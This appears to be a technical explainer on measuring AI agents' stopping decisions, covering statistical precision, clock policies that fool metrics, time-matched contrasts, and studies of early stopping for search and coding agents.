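The number of cases of the rarer kind limits the precision of a paired test, as it did with Finley's 51 tornadoes. The standard error of S is √(S(1 − S)/n), where *n* is the number of stop cases. With 50 stop cases and S = 0.9, the standard error is √(0.09/50) = 0.042, or about four percentage points. The 95% interval is then roughly 0.82 to 0.98. Halving the standard error would take 200 stop cases.

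Extra continue cases don't help much. If a test has 450 continue cases as well as the 50 stop cases, and C is also 0.9, the standard error of J is 0.045. Ten times as many continue cases would reduce it only to 0.043, while dividing the original 500 cases equally between the two kinds would reduce it to 0.027. If each run has a single stop case, cutting the same runs at more points adds only continue cases, so the tester needs more runs. Matched pairs avoid the problem because they contain equal numbers of both kinds.

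Even a perfect score should be reported with a confidence interval. ECT was right on all 36 clean snapshots, but a policy that wrongly refused 8% of such cases would still get all 36 right about one time in twenty.

These formulas assume independent cases, but decisions from the same dialogue are usually correlated. An error in interpreting a customer's first message, for example, may make every later decision in that conversation wrong. If each dialogue supplies *m* cases and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, the variance is multiplied by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With nine continue cases per dialogue and ρ = 0.3, this factor is 3.4, so 450 cases provide about as much information as 132 independent ones.

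The usual remedy is to resample whole dialogues. With 50 test dialogues, the tester draws 50 at random with replacement, keeps every case from each one drawn, and computes C, S and J. The tester repeats this several thousand times and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval. To compare two policies, the tester scores both on the same dialogues in each draw. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises testers to settle the unit of sampling and the dependence between observations before choosing an analysis.

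The right unit to resample can be larger than a pair. Liu and Han's 223 pairs come from only 151 original dialogues, since some dialogues appear once with a missing value and once with a missing tool. They therefore resampled the dialogues. GPT-5.4 averaged 80.7%, with an interval from 77.3% to 84.1%, and ranked first in 78% of the resamples.

Resampling can't reveal variation that the sample lacks. In Liu's snapshot study, the critic core wrongly finished on seven of the eight faults in every task, while ECT never did. Every resample therefore gave a difference of 87.5 points, and the published 95% interval runs from 87.5 to 87.5. The interval has no width because the artificial tasks are so alike, and a less uniform set could give a quite different figure.

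It also leaves out random variation in the model's outputs if each case was run only once. When Liu and colleagues ran AgentAbstain three times with two of their models, results on individual tasks flipped between runs, while overall pair credit changed by about three points or less. The interval on a single run was already about 5.5 points either way, so they warn against treating differences of a few points as a stable ranking.

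## Can a policy pass both tests without looking at the evidence?

Yes, a policy that ignores the evidence can do well on both C and S if most runs in the test should end at about the same step. An example is a clock policy, which continues until a fixed step and stops from that step onwards.

In an invented set of 90 pharmacy dialogues, the right turn to stop is turn 3 in 30 dialogues, turn 4 in another 30, and turn 5 in the last 30. A tester cuts each dialogue at every turn up to and including the right one, so a dialogue that should end at turn 3 gives two continue cases and one stop case. The whole set has 30 × (2 + 3 + 4) = 270 continue cases and 90 stop cases.

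A policy that stops from turn 3 is right on the 180 continue cases at turns 1 and 2, wrong on the other 90, and right on every stop case. Here is how it compares with later clocks:

| Policy | C | S | Accuracy | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always continue | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Stop from turn 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Stop from turn 4 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Stop from turn 5 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.33 |

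None of these policies uses the content of the dialogue, yet a J of 0.67 is well above the 0.44 that the pharmacy study's 32B model scored before training. Conversations in that study also typically last three to five turns. If they all lasted at least three turns, a policy that stops from turn 3 onward would score a J of about 0.75 on the study's test.

Yet the same clock would recommend a medicine at turn 3 even to a customer who had answered both questions with "I'm not sure".

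### Comparing cases at the same turn

Comparing continue cases and stop cases from the same turn fixes this, because a clock policy makes the same choice in every case at a given turn. At turn 3, "stop from turn 3" stops on all 30 stop cases and all 60 continue cases, so its C is 0, its S is 1 and its J is 0. Its J is also 0 at every other turn that has both kinds of case.

To get one figure for the whole test, the tester has to average the J values from the separate turns. The Mantel-Haenszel risk difference is a standard way to do this. Medical statisticians use it to compare two treatments across groups of patients, such as the patients of different hospitals, without letting differences between the hospitals distort the result. Qiu, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the Role of the Mantel-Haenszel Risk Difference Estimator*, give the formula. For stopping, each turn takes the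 place of a hospital. If a turn has *m* continue cases and *n* stop cases, its weight is

w = mn / (m + n)

and the pooled figure is the sum of w × J over the turns, divided by the sum of the weights. A turn with many cases of both kinds gets a large weight because it measures J more precisely. A turn with only one kind gets a weight of zero.

Suppose that a fourth policy reads the dialogues. It always continues at turns 1 and 2 and always stops at turn 5. At the two turns in between, it does this:

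| Turn | Stops on continue cases | Stops on stop cases | J | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 12 of 60 | 24 of 30 | 0.60 | 20 |
| 4 | 12 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 0.50 | 15 |

The policy that reads the dialogue has a pooled J within turns of (20 × 0.60 + 15 × 0.50)/35 = 0.56, while every policy that looks only at the turn number gets 0. Its ordinary J is C + S − 1 = 0.91 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.81, only 0.14 higher than that of "stop from turn 3". Ordinary J therefore makes reading the dialogue look less useful than it is.

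The average makes sense even if the policy is better at some turns than others. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) points out that people often assume the method requires equal performance, but it doesn't. When J varies, the average depends on how many cases the test has at each turn. Qiu and colleagues warn that those weights can be hard to justify, so it is worth publishing J for each turn as well.

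The pooled figure can't replace C and S either. Turns 1, 2 and 5 have a weight of zero, so a policy could recommend a medicine to every customer at turn 1 without lowering its score. The within-turn figure measures only whether the policy tells cases apart at turns where both choices could be right.

Training on matched pairs at the same step can also keep a model from simply learning to stop when a dialogue gets long, which it might do if it learned only from examples of good stops. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) find a point in a simulated medical conversation where one question and answer makes a correct diagnosis much more likely, then replace that exchange with one that leaves the success rate below 30%. Both versions have the same number of exchanges, but the model should stop only in the original.

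They also compare each model with a clock that stops every run at the model's average stopping step. This check is useful when a test has no labels for individual decisions, because both policies take the same number of steps on average, so any difference in success comes from which runs the model ends early. A clock set to a different step might do better, so a tester should try every step.

Medical researchers have had a similar problem with alarms for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In tests, the record of a patient who develops sepsis ends when the sepsis begins, while other patients' records may run until they leave intensive care. *MGP-AttTCN*, a paper on one such alarm, describes record length as a strong clue in itself, because half of the sepsis patients in its data fell ill within 3.4 hours of admission. It therefore cuts the other patients' records to matching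 lengths.

Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, measured how time matching changes the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen sepsis case above a randomly chosen control. On the American data that the model came from, matching lowered this score by 0.14 when the model made one prediction per patient, six hours before the end of the record, and by 0.06 when it made one every hour. But matching raised the score by 0.04 when they used each patient's highest prediction, since a longer stay gives a control more chances of a high value. On German data, matching hardly changed the first two scores. So time matching doesn't always make a model look worse, and the size of its effect has to be measured on each test.

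### Agents that call a source useless and keep searching

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (October 2026), Zhang, Wan and colleagues compared decisions at the same step to find out what makes language-model agents stop.

The agents answer questions that require two facts. Each question comes with a knowledge base of ten paragraphs, two of which contain the facts. The agent can search for an article, look up a keyword in the current article, or submit an answer, and it has eight actions in total. It continues by consulting the knowledge base again and stops by answering, from memory if necessary.

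The researchers then make the search tool fail. A failed search returns a paragraph from some other question's knowledge base, which is almost always useless. There are six regimes:

- the tool always works
- the tool always fails
- the tool fails once, twice or three times and then recovers (three regimes)
- the tool works twice and then fails from the third result on.

An agent that gives up after one useless result does badly when the tool would have recovered, and one that never gives up wastes all its actions when the tool wouldn't have. The last regime also separates the number of consecutive useless results from the number of steps taken, which are equal when a tool fails from the start.

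After each result, the researchers copy the conversation and ask the agent in the copy whether the result was useful or useless. They then throw the copy away, so the question can't affect what the agent does next.

The agents were good at judging whether what they found was useful. Every agent with recorded judgments called a failing source's results useless 97 to 100% of the time. Most also recognised a useful paragraph when they first found one 77 to 98% of the time, but the weakest model did so only 57% of the time.

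The agents rarely acted on these judgments. After five "useless" judgments in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions. Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, answered on 1 of 292. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one. When the researchers forced it to answer at this point, it got 114 right.

The two exceptions were Claude Sonnet 5 and Search-R1, a model trained to use a search engine. Sonnet ran out of actions on 29 of 65 such questions, so it often stopped in time. Search-R1 answered 18%, but it also labeled 89% of *working* results useless, which makes its judgments hard to interpret.

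In this test, a source that had failed five times in a row never recovered, so expecting it to recover was not a good reason to continue. For the three smallest models, answering immediately was right 15 to 17% of the time, and continuing was right at most 7%. The agents' own estimates don't explain their behaviour either. Of the 595 points where Llama-3.1-8B reported a better chance from answering immediately, it answered immediately at only 32.

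### An index that a clock can pass

The researchers had planned to measure stopping with an *integration index*, the share of decisions on which the agent answers after four or five failed results in a row minus the share after one or two. An agent that lets the evidence build up should get a positive value.

An agent that always answers with its sixth action also passes both tests without looking at the evidence. When the tool fails from the start, this agent never answers after one or two failures. It answers after five failures but not after four, so it answers at half of those later points, and its index is +0.5.

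Zhang and colleagues replaced the index with a *time-matched contrast*, written Δ. It compares two groups of decisions at the same step, in both of which the agent has just judged the latest result useless:

- in the first group, the agent judged every result so far useless
- in the second, it judged useful at least one of the results that came between the first and the latest.

Δ is the share of the first group on which the agent answers, minus the share of the second group on which it answers. The researchers compute it after three, four, five and six results and pool the four values with the Mantel-Haenszel formula. They leave out the final action, where the agent must answer or fail.

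The calculation is the same as for J within turns, but neither group has labels for the right choice. Δ measures what the agent's stopping responds to, and the researchers measure success separately.

They tested both measures on simulated agents whose rules they knew:

| Simulated agent | Integration index | Δ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never stops | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Answers with its last action | 0.00 | 0.00 |
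| Answers with its sixth action | +0.50 | 0.00 |
| Becomes likelier to answer as time passes | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Answers after 3 useless judgments in a row | +0.39 | +1.00 |
| Answers after 5 useless judgments in a row | +0.44 | +0.38 |
| Answers after 7 useless judgments in a row | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The index ranks the clock above both agents that follow the evidence, while Δ is zero for every time-driven agent. But as the last row shows, an agent with a sensible rule that needs more evidence than the budget allows gets the same Δ as one that never stops.

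### Success doesn't reveal a clock

If an agent keeps searching because it doesn't know that its actions are limited, telling it about the limit should help. The researchers tried this by stating the budget and showing a countdown. They also told the agent that an unanswered question counts as wrong and that it may answer from memory.

They also tried an *enforced rule*, under which the program that runs the agent removes every option except answering after five useless judgments in a row. Success here is the share of correct answers, averaged over the six regimes:

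| Model | Success, unaided | Success, told budget | Success, enforced rule | Δ, unaided | Δ, told budget | Δ, enforced rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.24 | −0.11 | −0.18 | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.33 | −0.02 | −0.10 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.47 | −0.06 | −0.20 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.57 | −0.07 | 0.00 | +0.33 |

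On success alone, stating the budget looks about as good as the enforced rule for three of the models and clearly better for Qwen2.5-7B. But only the enforced rule gives a positive Δ. As the researchers say, this is true by construction, because the rule stops on exactly the judgments that Δ uses. Its Δ values are well below 1 because the rule never stops an agent after three or four results. The more informative result is that none of the agents that knew their budget had a positive Δ.

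Other instructions did little better. When the researchers wrote the five-judgment rule into the prompt and left the agent to follow it, Δ reached only +0.09 for Llama and +0.08 for Qwen3-32B, and was negative for the other two. Showing the three smaller models a running count of their useless judgments gave Δ values between −0.14 and −0.24.

Evidence-driven stopping does not always give the best results. When the prompt put a price on each search, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rose to 0.66, compared with 0.61 under the enforced rule on the same questions. It answered almost every question, and it was about as likely to stop at a given step whether the source had failed from the start or only from the third result. It often knew the answer from memory, so stopping without regard to the evidence did little to lower its success. The priced runs also handled badly formatted replies better, which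 accounts for some of the difference. A company that only wanted correct answers to these questions might reasonably choose the priced version.

### Changing the budget

A policy that waits for the deadline can be caught by moving the deadline. Zhang and colleagues doubled the budget from 8 actions to 16. These are the results when the tool always fails, with the median taken over the questions that the agent answered:

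| Model | Condition | Median answering action | Tool calls per question | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Told budget | 8 → 16 | 6.8 → 13.4 | 9% → 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Told budget | 8 → 16 | 7.0 → 14.4 | 6% → 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Told budget | 8 → 16 | 5.8 → 12.0 | 20% → 18% |
| Qwen3-32B | Told budget | 6 → 7 | 4.6 → 6.7 | 33% → 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Enforced rule | 2 → 2 | 2.8 → 2.8 | 10% → 9% |
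| Llama-3.1-8B | Enforced rule | 6 → 6 | 5.1 → 5.2 | 14% → 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | Enforced rule | 6 → 6 | 5.1 → 5.5 | 15% → 16% |
| Qwen3-32B | Enforced rule | 6 → 6 | 5.0 → 5.0 | 27% → 29% |

The three smaller models answered at the 16th action instead of the 8th and made about twice as many tool calls, but they did not answer more questions correctly. Under the enforced rule, the timing of their answers did not change. Qwen2.5-7B still answers at the second action because it often gives up after one useless result, before the rule can apply.

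Waiting for the deadline is not a fault if calls are free, because the agent loses nothing by using them all. In practice, calls take time and money, and the deadline may be far away. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), for example, many runs by coding agents ended only at an 80-step cap.

The enforced rule also adds overhead, because the agent must make a judgment after every result. If each judgment uses as many resources as a search, the rule does worse than stating the budget. The researchers avoided this overhead for three of the four open models by reading the judgment from the reasoning the agent already writes.

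Doubling the budget is an easy test to run because it needs no labels or record of the agent's judgments. But a fixed clock that always answers at the sixth action would pass it, since its stopping point doesn't depend on the budget. Also, an agent that stops later when it has more actions left isn't necessarily following the deadline, because a larger budget gives it more chances to benefit if the tool recovers. The result here is persuasive because the extra calls didn't raise success and Δ, which does detect a fixed clock, wasn't positive for any of these agents.

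### When a negative contrast is sensible

Most of the unaided agents' Δ values are slightly negative, but this does not show that the agents stop less when the evidence favours stopping more. In the second group of decisions, the agent has already found something it judged useful and may have enough to answer the question, so stopping to answer is often sensible. An agent that stops both when it has found something and when a source seems dead could have a Δ near zero, because the two habits cancel out.

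Zhang and colleagues therefore fitted a model that estimates the two effects separately while allowing for the step and the regime. For the three smaller models without help, each extra useless judgment lowered the probability of answering by 0.01 to 0.02. Under the enforced rule, each one raised it by 0.15 to 0.17. So the smaller models seem to ignore the run of useless results. But the estimate rests on relatively few decisions, because only 5 to 31% of those in each fit followed an earlier useful result, and the others can't be used to separate the effect of the run from the passage of time.

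The separation matters for Qwen3-32B. With its budget stated, it had a Δ of 0.00, as a clock would. But in the fitted model, it became more likely to answer with each useless judgment (+0.04) and after an earlier useful one (+0.11), so it may have been using the evidence in both ways. The effect of useless judgments disappeared on 300 new questions, so the clock explanation is still more likely.

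The measure's history is another reason for caution. The researchers had predicted that Qwen3-32B's integration index would stay near zero when they stated its budget. It was +0.32, which would have counted against them under the original plan. They added the time-matched contrast in a later amendment, after seeing results on the same questions. There is a good argument for the change, since a simulated clock passes the first index, but researchers can usually find a good argument for replacing a measure that gave an unfavorable result.

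The 300 new questions were a fair answer to this. The researchers named Δ as the main measure in advance, and all nineteen of their tests passed. Δ was between −0.09 and −0.03 for the unaided agents and between +0.30 and +0.35 under the enforced rule. They kept the plan in their own document rather than an outside registry, so readers have to take their word that the plan came first.

It is less certain how far the findings extend. Each knowledge base has ten paragraphs, and an irrelevant paragraph is much easier to recognise than an out-of-date or incomplete one. When the failed results were on the right topic but useless, the four open models judged them less accurately and, on 2 to 23% of questions, answered after judging five results useless. Most of the experiments used open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The strongest model, Claude Sonnet 5, ran on only 100 questions, and it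 was the only one whose unaided stopping partly followed the evidence. At the same step, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the source had failed from the start than if it had failed from the third result.

The threshold of five also suits this test, where a source that recovers does so after at most three failures. In an extra regime where the source recovered after five, the enforced rule made Qwen3-8B stop just before the tool started working, and its success rate fell from 41% to 20%. Its stops still followed the evidence, but the threshold was too low for failures that lasted this long.

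A positive Δ doesn't require much understanding of the evidence either. The researchers ran the enforced rule with a crude word counter in place of the agent's judgment. The counter marked a result as useless if fewer than a quarter of the question's main words appeared near the beginning of the text. Success was about the same as with the agent's judgment. Matching by time rules out policies that only count steps, but a policy can still pass by counting the words a result shares with the question.

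## Do scores on single decisions predict whole runs?

Scores on single decisions predict whole runs only roughly. A run contains many decisions, and a single wrong stop ends it, so even a low rate of wrong stops per decision can end a large share of runs too early.

Consider a five-turn pharmacy conversation in which the policy should continue four times and then stop. If its errors are independent and equally likely at every turn, its chance of getting through the first four turns without stopping early is C⁴, where C is its chance of correctly continuing on a single turn.

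Once it reaches the right stopping point, it takes one extra turn with probability 1 − S, a second with probability (1 − S)², and so on. The expected number of extra turns is the sum of that series, (1 − S)/S. Here are the results for the 7B model from the pharmacy study:

| | Untrained | Trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C | 0.975 | 0.944 |
| S | 0.155 | 0.926 |
| Chance of not stopping early, C⁴ | 0.90 | 0.79 |
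| Chance of stopping at exactly the right turn, C⁴ × S | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Expected extra turns after the right stopping point | 5.5 | 0.08 |

In a conversation of this length, training raised the chance of stopping too early from 10% to 21%, although C fell by only three points.

A policy needs a much higher C to get through longer runs. Over 50 continue points, a policy with C = 0.975 has a 28% chance of getting through, and one with C = 0.944 has a 6% chance. A policy would need a C of 0.998 to get through 90% of the time.

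### Why the real figures may differ

Errors from the same conversation are usually related. If the trained model errs on 5.6% of continue turns, the share of five-turn conversations it ends early could be as low as 5.6%, if it errs on all four continue turns of the same few conversations, or as high as 22.4%, if it never errs twice in one conversation. If errors were independent, the share would be 21%, which is close to the worst case.

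The error rate probably also changes from turn to turn, since premature stops are likeliest when only one fact is missing.

The estimate of extra turns is even less certain. Each pharmacy conversation ends where the pharmacist stopped, so the test has no cases from later turns, and S describes only the first chance to stop. If the probability of stopping varies between conversations, the average number of extra turns can be much higher than the formula predicts. Suppose the untrained model stops with probability 0.29 per turn in half of the conversations and 0.02 in the other half. Its S is still 0.155, but the expected number of extra turns is about 26 instead of 5.5.

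### States that a policy creates for itself

A test built from a pharmacist's log also gives the policy a better history than it would produce on its own, because the pharmacist asked the earlier questions in every case. A policy that asks "How do you feel?" and hears "Not great" may reach turn 4 without knowing about the fever or the cough, and the log may contain no case like that.

The same problem affects training. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017) compares two ways of training an agent to follow written directions through a simulator made from photographs of real buildings. In the first, the agent always took the correct next step, so it only saw places on the shortest route. In the second, it chose its own steps and learned the best next step from wherever it ended up. The second method raised the success rate from 27.1% to 38.6% in buildings the agent had trained in, but only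 from 19.6% to 21.8% in new ones.

A simulator can label states that no expert visited because it can compute the shortest route from any place, but there is no equivalent computation for a conversation that the pharmacist never had. Testers can still score each policy on the states it reaches, as Levy and colleagues did for search queries. Someone then has to label those states, and different policies face different cases.

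### Whole-run scores can be one-sided too

Scoring the finished run avoids some of these problems, because the policy's earlier choices affect the situations it faces later. But a score based only on final success doesn't penalize extra work, so the safest policy is often to keep going. Under a score that only penalizes work, the best policy is to stop immediately, before doing anything.

Robot navigation has a well-known example, called *oracle success*. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* counts a run as a success if the agent chooses to stop within three metres of the goal. It also reports oracle success, which is how often the agent would have succeeded if it had stopped at the point on its path closest to the goal. An agent that wandered through the whole building and never stopped would score 100% on oracle success.

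The paper reports both success and oracle success to separate finding the goal from recognising it. On the test set, people had 86.4% success and 90.2% oracle success, so they stopped in the right place on 96% of the runs that came near the goal. The trained agent had 20.4% success and 26.6% oracle success, a ratio of 77%. The ratio was 72% for a baseline that turned in a random direction and took five steps forward. This ratio is only a rough guide to stopping, because five steps leave little chance to overshoot, but the trained agent's advantage over this baseline is small.

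*On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) presents a working group's recommendations for testing navigation. Some earlier tests had ended a run and counted it as a success as soon as the agent came close to the goal. The group objected that an agent might stumble on the goal without recognising it. They recommended giving the agent a DONE action, judging its position when it takes that action and "not at some favorable preceding time", and counting any run without DONE as a failure.

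They also recommended a score that combines success with the length of the path:

SPL = average over runs of *s* × ℓ / max(*d*, ℓ)

Here *s* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, ℓ is the length of the shortest path, and *d* is the distance the agent travelled. An agent that always succeeds but takes twice the shortest path scores 0.5. An agent that stops at once or never stops scores 0. A failed run scores 0 whatever its length, so SPL does not reward a lost agent for giving up.

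*MMGR* (2025), a benchmark for video-generation models, still reports oracle success alongside success that requires stopping in the right place.

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the two kinds of score can differ. It tests 20 models on 1,000 simulated household tasks, such as turning on a lamp. The agent sees only camera images, is not told when an action has worked, and must end with a report on the result. W counts the runs that leave the house in the right state, and B counts those that also end with a correct report.

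| Model | W | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking version | 30.7% | 26.4% |

The first two models did the tasks about equally well, but InternVL often continued until it ran out of steps. Which of the two Qwen versions ranks higher depends on the score used. The researchers warn that a small gap between W and B doesn't prove good judgement, because a model that rarely completes a task and always reports success also has a small gap.

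### Replaying recorded runs

To compare stopping rules on whole runs, Yang and colleagues recorded about 6,000 runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with hidden tests that check each fix. The models worked inside two scaffolds, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent, programs that pass a model's commands to the computer and return the output.

For most runs, the researchers repeated the recorded commands in a sandbox, without calling the model, and saved the patch after each command. In newer runs, they saved the patches as the agent worked. They scored the intermediate patches with the hidden tests, though not every patch for four of the models. They also calculated each run's total cost up to each command.

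Replaying a stopping rule on such a record gives the same distribution of results as running it live if three conditions hold:

- the rule decides only from what the agent has seen so far
- the rule does nothing except end the run or choose one of its existing patches
- the record preserves everything that the rule and the scorer use.

Changing the prompt, asking the agent a question or fine-tuning the model alters the run before it stops, so testing any of these requires new runs.

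The last condition is hard to verify fully. The reconstructed final patch matched the recorded one in 4,009 of 4,012 runs, but this doesn't prove that every intermediate patch was reconstructed correctly.

Replay also needs far fewer tasks than separate runs to detect a change. On one set of tasks, detecting a two-point change in the share of bugs fixed would take 56 tasks with replay. Separate runs would take 1,184, which is more than the whole benchmark contains.

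### When does stopping early lose a fix?

The study's main rule, the two-pass rule, submits a patch once it has passed the agent's own tests twice. Yang and colleagues explain the loss in quality from such a rule by splitting it into three factors.

Let Q be 1 if a patch passes the hidden tests and 0 if it fails. In one run, stopping early changes the result by Q(patch at the stop) − Q(final patch). This difference is zero if the stopping rule never fires or if the agent would not have edited the patch after the stop.

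Suppose the rule fires in a share *r* of runs, and the patch would later have changed in a share *u* of those. Only a share *ru* of all runs can then have a different result. Among these, let δ be the *net repair*, which is the share of patches that the later work fixes minus the share that it breaks. Averaging over all runs gives

change in share of bugs fixed = −*r* × *u* × δ

With Qwen3.6-27B in SWE-agent, the rule fired in 88% of runs, the patch later changed in 40% of those, and the net repair was 0.08. Multiplying the three gives 0.028, so stopping early lowered the share of bugs fixed by 2.8 points. With the same model in mini-SWE-agent, the loss was only 0.3 points. The net repair was similar (0.07), but the patch later changed in only 10% of the runs where the rule fired. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the net repair was −0.18, meaning that later changes broke more patches than they fixed,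 so stopping early raised the share of bugs fixed by 0.9 points.

A developer can measure *r*, *u* and the saving in cost from ordinary runs. Only δ requires the hidden tests.

The decomposition also shows why the label on a single decision can mislead. In mini-SWE-agent, 25 to 34% of the runs that passed one of the agent's own tests did so with a patch that failed the hidden tests. A tester who labels decisions by whether the patch is correct would count stopping there as premature. But the agent later fixed the patch in only 2 to 6% of the runs, so stopping would have lost nothing in most of these cases.

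Unnecessary continuing was also common. When asked at its first passing test whether to submit, Qwen3.6-27B answered yes in only 6 to 7% of 439 cases. In 61 to 72% of the cases where it chose to continue, the patch already passed the hidden tests. A second copy of the model, given only the bug report, the patch and the test result, did somewhat better, accepting 112 of 272 patches that were already correct (S = 0.41). Using its verdicts saved 14.0% of the cost and lost 0.5 points. On the same runs, the rule that counts two passes saved 20.8% for the same loss.

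### How much did stopping save?

In a planned replication on 386 new runs of Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, the two-pass rule cut the cost by 22.8%, counting input and output tokens but not the computer time for running tests. The share of bugs fixed fell by 1.0 percentage point.

The rule did not pass the test the researchers had set in advance, which was *non-inferiority*, meaning that the rule is not worse by more than an agreed margin. The whole 95% interval had to lie above −2 points, and it didn't, so a loss of more than two points remains possible. Stopping at the first pass saved more, 24 to 31% across the sets of runs, but lost up to 3.9 points.

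The researchers calculated how much a perfect stopping rule could save if it read the hidden tests and could stop only when the agent's own tests passed. For Qwen3.6-27B, it could save 57% in SWE-agent and 25% in mini-SWE-agent without losing any fixes. For models that rarely saw their own tests pass, it could save at most 5%, and for some less than 1%. A good stopping rule can therefore look useless or valuable depending on the agent.

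The best rule also depends on what a fix is worth, as with the cost ratios for single decisions. In SWE-agent, stopping at the first pass was best when a fix was worth up to 300,000 tokens. When a fix was worth ten million tokens, waiting for the fourth or fifth pass was better.

The team also fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B to imitate the two-pass rule and tested it with new runs. It saved 30.0% and lost 1.2 points on average over six rounds of training. It had made almost the same decisions as the rule at the passing tests in the original agent's recorded runs. But on its own runs, it also submitted more often without any passing test, which checking only its decisions at passing tests could not detect.

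### A scoring error that changed the conclusion

A recording error at first made stopping early look safe in the replication. Git, a program that tracks changes to code, lets programmers "stage" edits to mark them for the next saved version. The recorded patches left out staged edits, so if an agent had staged all its work, its final patch looked empty and counted as a failure. This made running to the end look worse than it was.

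Yang and colleagues replayed the affected runs and corrected the scores:

| Comparison with running to the end | Original scoring | Corrected scoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-pass rule, replication | 0.0 points | −1.0 points |
| First-pass rule, fresh tasks | −3.0 points | −3.9 points |
| Submitting the last patch that passed, replication | +1.3 points | +0.3 points |
| Submitting the last patch that passed, new projects | +3.2 points | 0.0 points |

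The two-pass rule had passed the non-inferiority test with the original scores. The researchers withdrew the claim that the rule was non-inferior and the claim that submitting the last passing patch improved the results.

The benchmark's official scoring program had matched the original scores, but only because it received the same incomplete patches. The correction still leaves out new files and doesn't repair patches whose edits were only partly staged.

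### Step caps and fixed rounds

A step cap is a clock policy for whole runs, and many agents already have one. Yang and colleagues replayed a cap proposed by Gao and Peng in 2026, which ends a run when it reaches the 75th percentile of the agent's usual run lengths. The cap saved 13 to 21% of the cost but lost 8 to 16 points, because capped runs counted as failures. Letting the agent submit its current patch at the cap reduced the loss to at most 4.3 points. The two-pass rule saved 18 to 23% of the cost on the same runs and lost less than three points. All of these figures use the uncorrected scoring, so the differences may not be exact.

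A constant policy can also win a whole-run comparison. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) replayed conversations in which one model drafts an answer and another criticises it, for up to six rounds. On 60 test questions, a rule that stopped when successive drafts had nearly the same meaning saved 38% of the tokens at about the same quality. But always stopping after the first draft saved 86%, and it was the only practical rule to pass the study's non-inferiority test.

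This result has more to do with the questions than with stopping. As Shrivastava points out, the questions have short answers that a single draft can often get right, so the test contains few cases where continuing helps. Picking the best-scoring draft for each question would have raised quality by 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the scores came from a small language model and were noisy. Some of that gain is probably luck, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high even if all the drafts are equally good.

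### Halting runs that are going to fail

Stopping when the work is finished accounts for about half of the possible saving. For Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, a rule with perfect hindsight that could stop a run at any point would save 75% of the cost. Of those 75 points, 39 come from stopping as soon as the patch is correct, and 36 come from abandoning runs that never succeed.

In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for the second kind of saving. They ran a coding agent based on Ministral 3 8B, a small open model, on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. They used 180 runs to train the monitor and the other 120 to test it. A run that succeeds when left alone is a continue case, and one that fails is a stop case.

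At each step, the monitor raises an alarm if any of seven learned rules applies. The rules combine signs such as tool errors, repeated failed actions, and the amount of editing and testing so far. A single alarm isn't enough to halt the run. The monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1, and at each step it multiplies the score by

exp(λ*x*) / (1 − *q* + *q* exp(λ))

where *x* is 1 for an alarm and 0 otherwise. It halts the run when the score reaches 100. With the published settings, λ = 0.328 and *q* = 0.78, an alarm multiplies the score by about 1.07 and a quiet step by about 0.77. The monitor therefore needs at least 73 alarms, and each quiet step cancels about four of them. A run that fails before step 73 is over before the monitor can act.

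On the 120 test runs, the monitor did this:

| | Monitor let it run | Monitor halted it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Run would succeed (22)** | 19 | 3 |
| **Run would fail (98)** | 69 | 29 |

The monitor saved 34.46% of the tokens, but wrongly halted 3 of the 22 successful runs and missed 69 of the 98 failures. In the terms used for single decisions, C is 0.86, S is 0.30 and J is 0.16. With so few successes, the standard error of J is about 0.09, so the result is only weak evidence that the monitor can tell successful runs from failures. Halting the same number of runs at random would have stopped about six successful ones on average.

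The researchers also prove limits on how often the monitor halts a run that would have succeeded. The limits assume that new runs resemble the old ones and that replacing some of the training runs has little effect on the monitor's behaviour. The rate was 2.9% in training and 13.6% in the test, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 35% for the test figure.

The reported benefit is that 21.6% of the runs left to finish succeeded, compared with 18.3% without the monitor. This comparison leaves out the runs that would have succeeded if the monitor hadn't stopped them. With the monitor, the agent fixed 19 bugs instead of 22, but used about 24% fewer tokens per fix. The monitor is worth using for someone who can use the saved tokens on other bugs, but not for someone who needs as many of these 120 fixed as possible.

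## Which other metrics can a trivial strategy satisfy?

Tests of customer service, safety and general knowledge can also give good scores to programs that ignore the task. There are three common causes:

- The scorer counts the starting state as a success, so doing nothing passes.
- The test contains only one kind of case, so one fixed response is always right.
- The program chooses which cases count towards its score, so it can leave out the hard ones.

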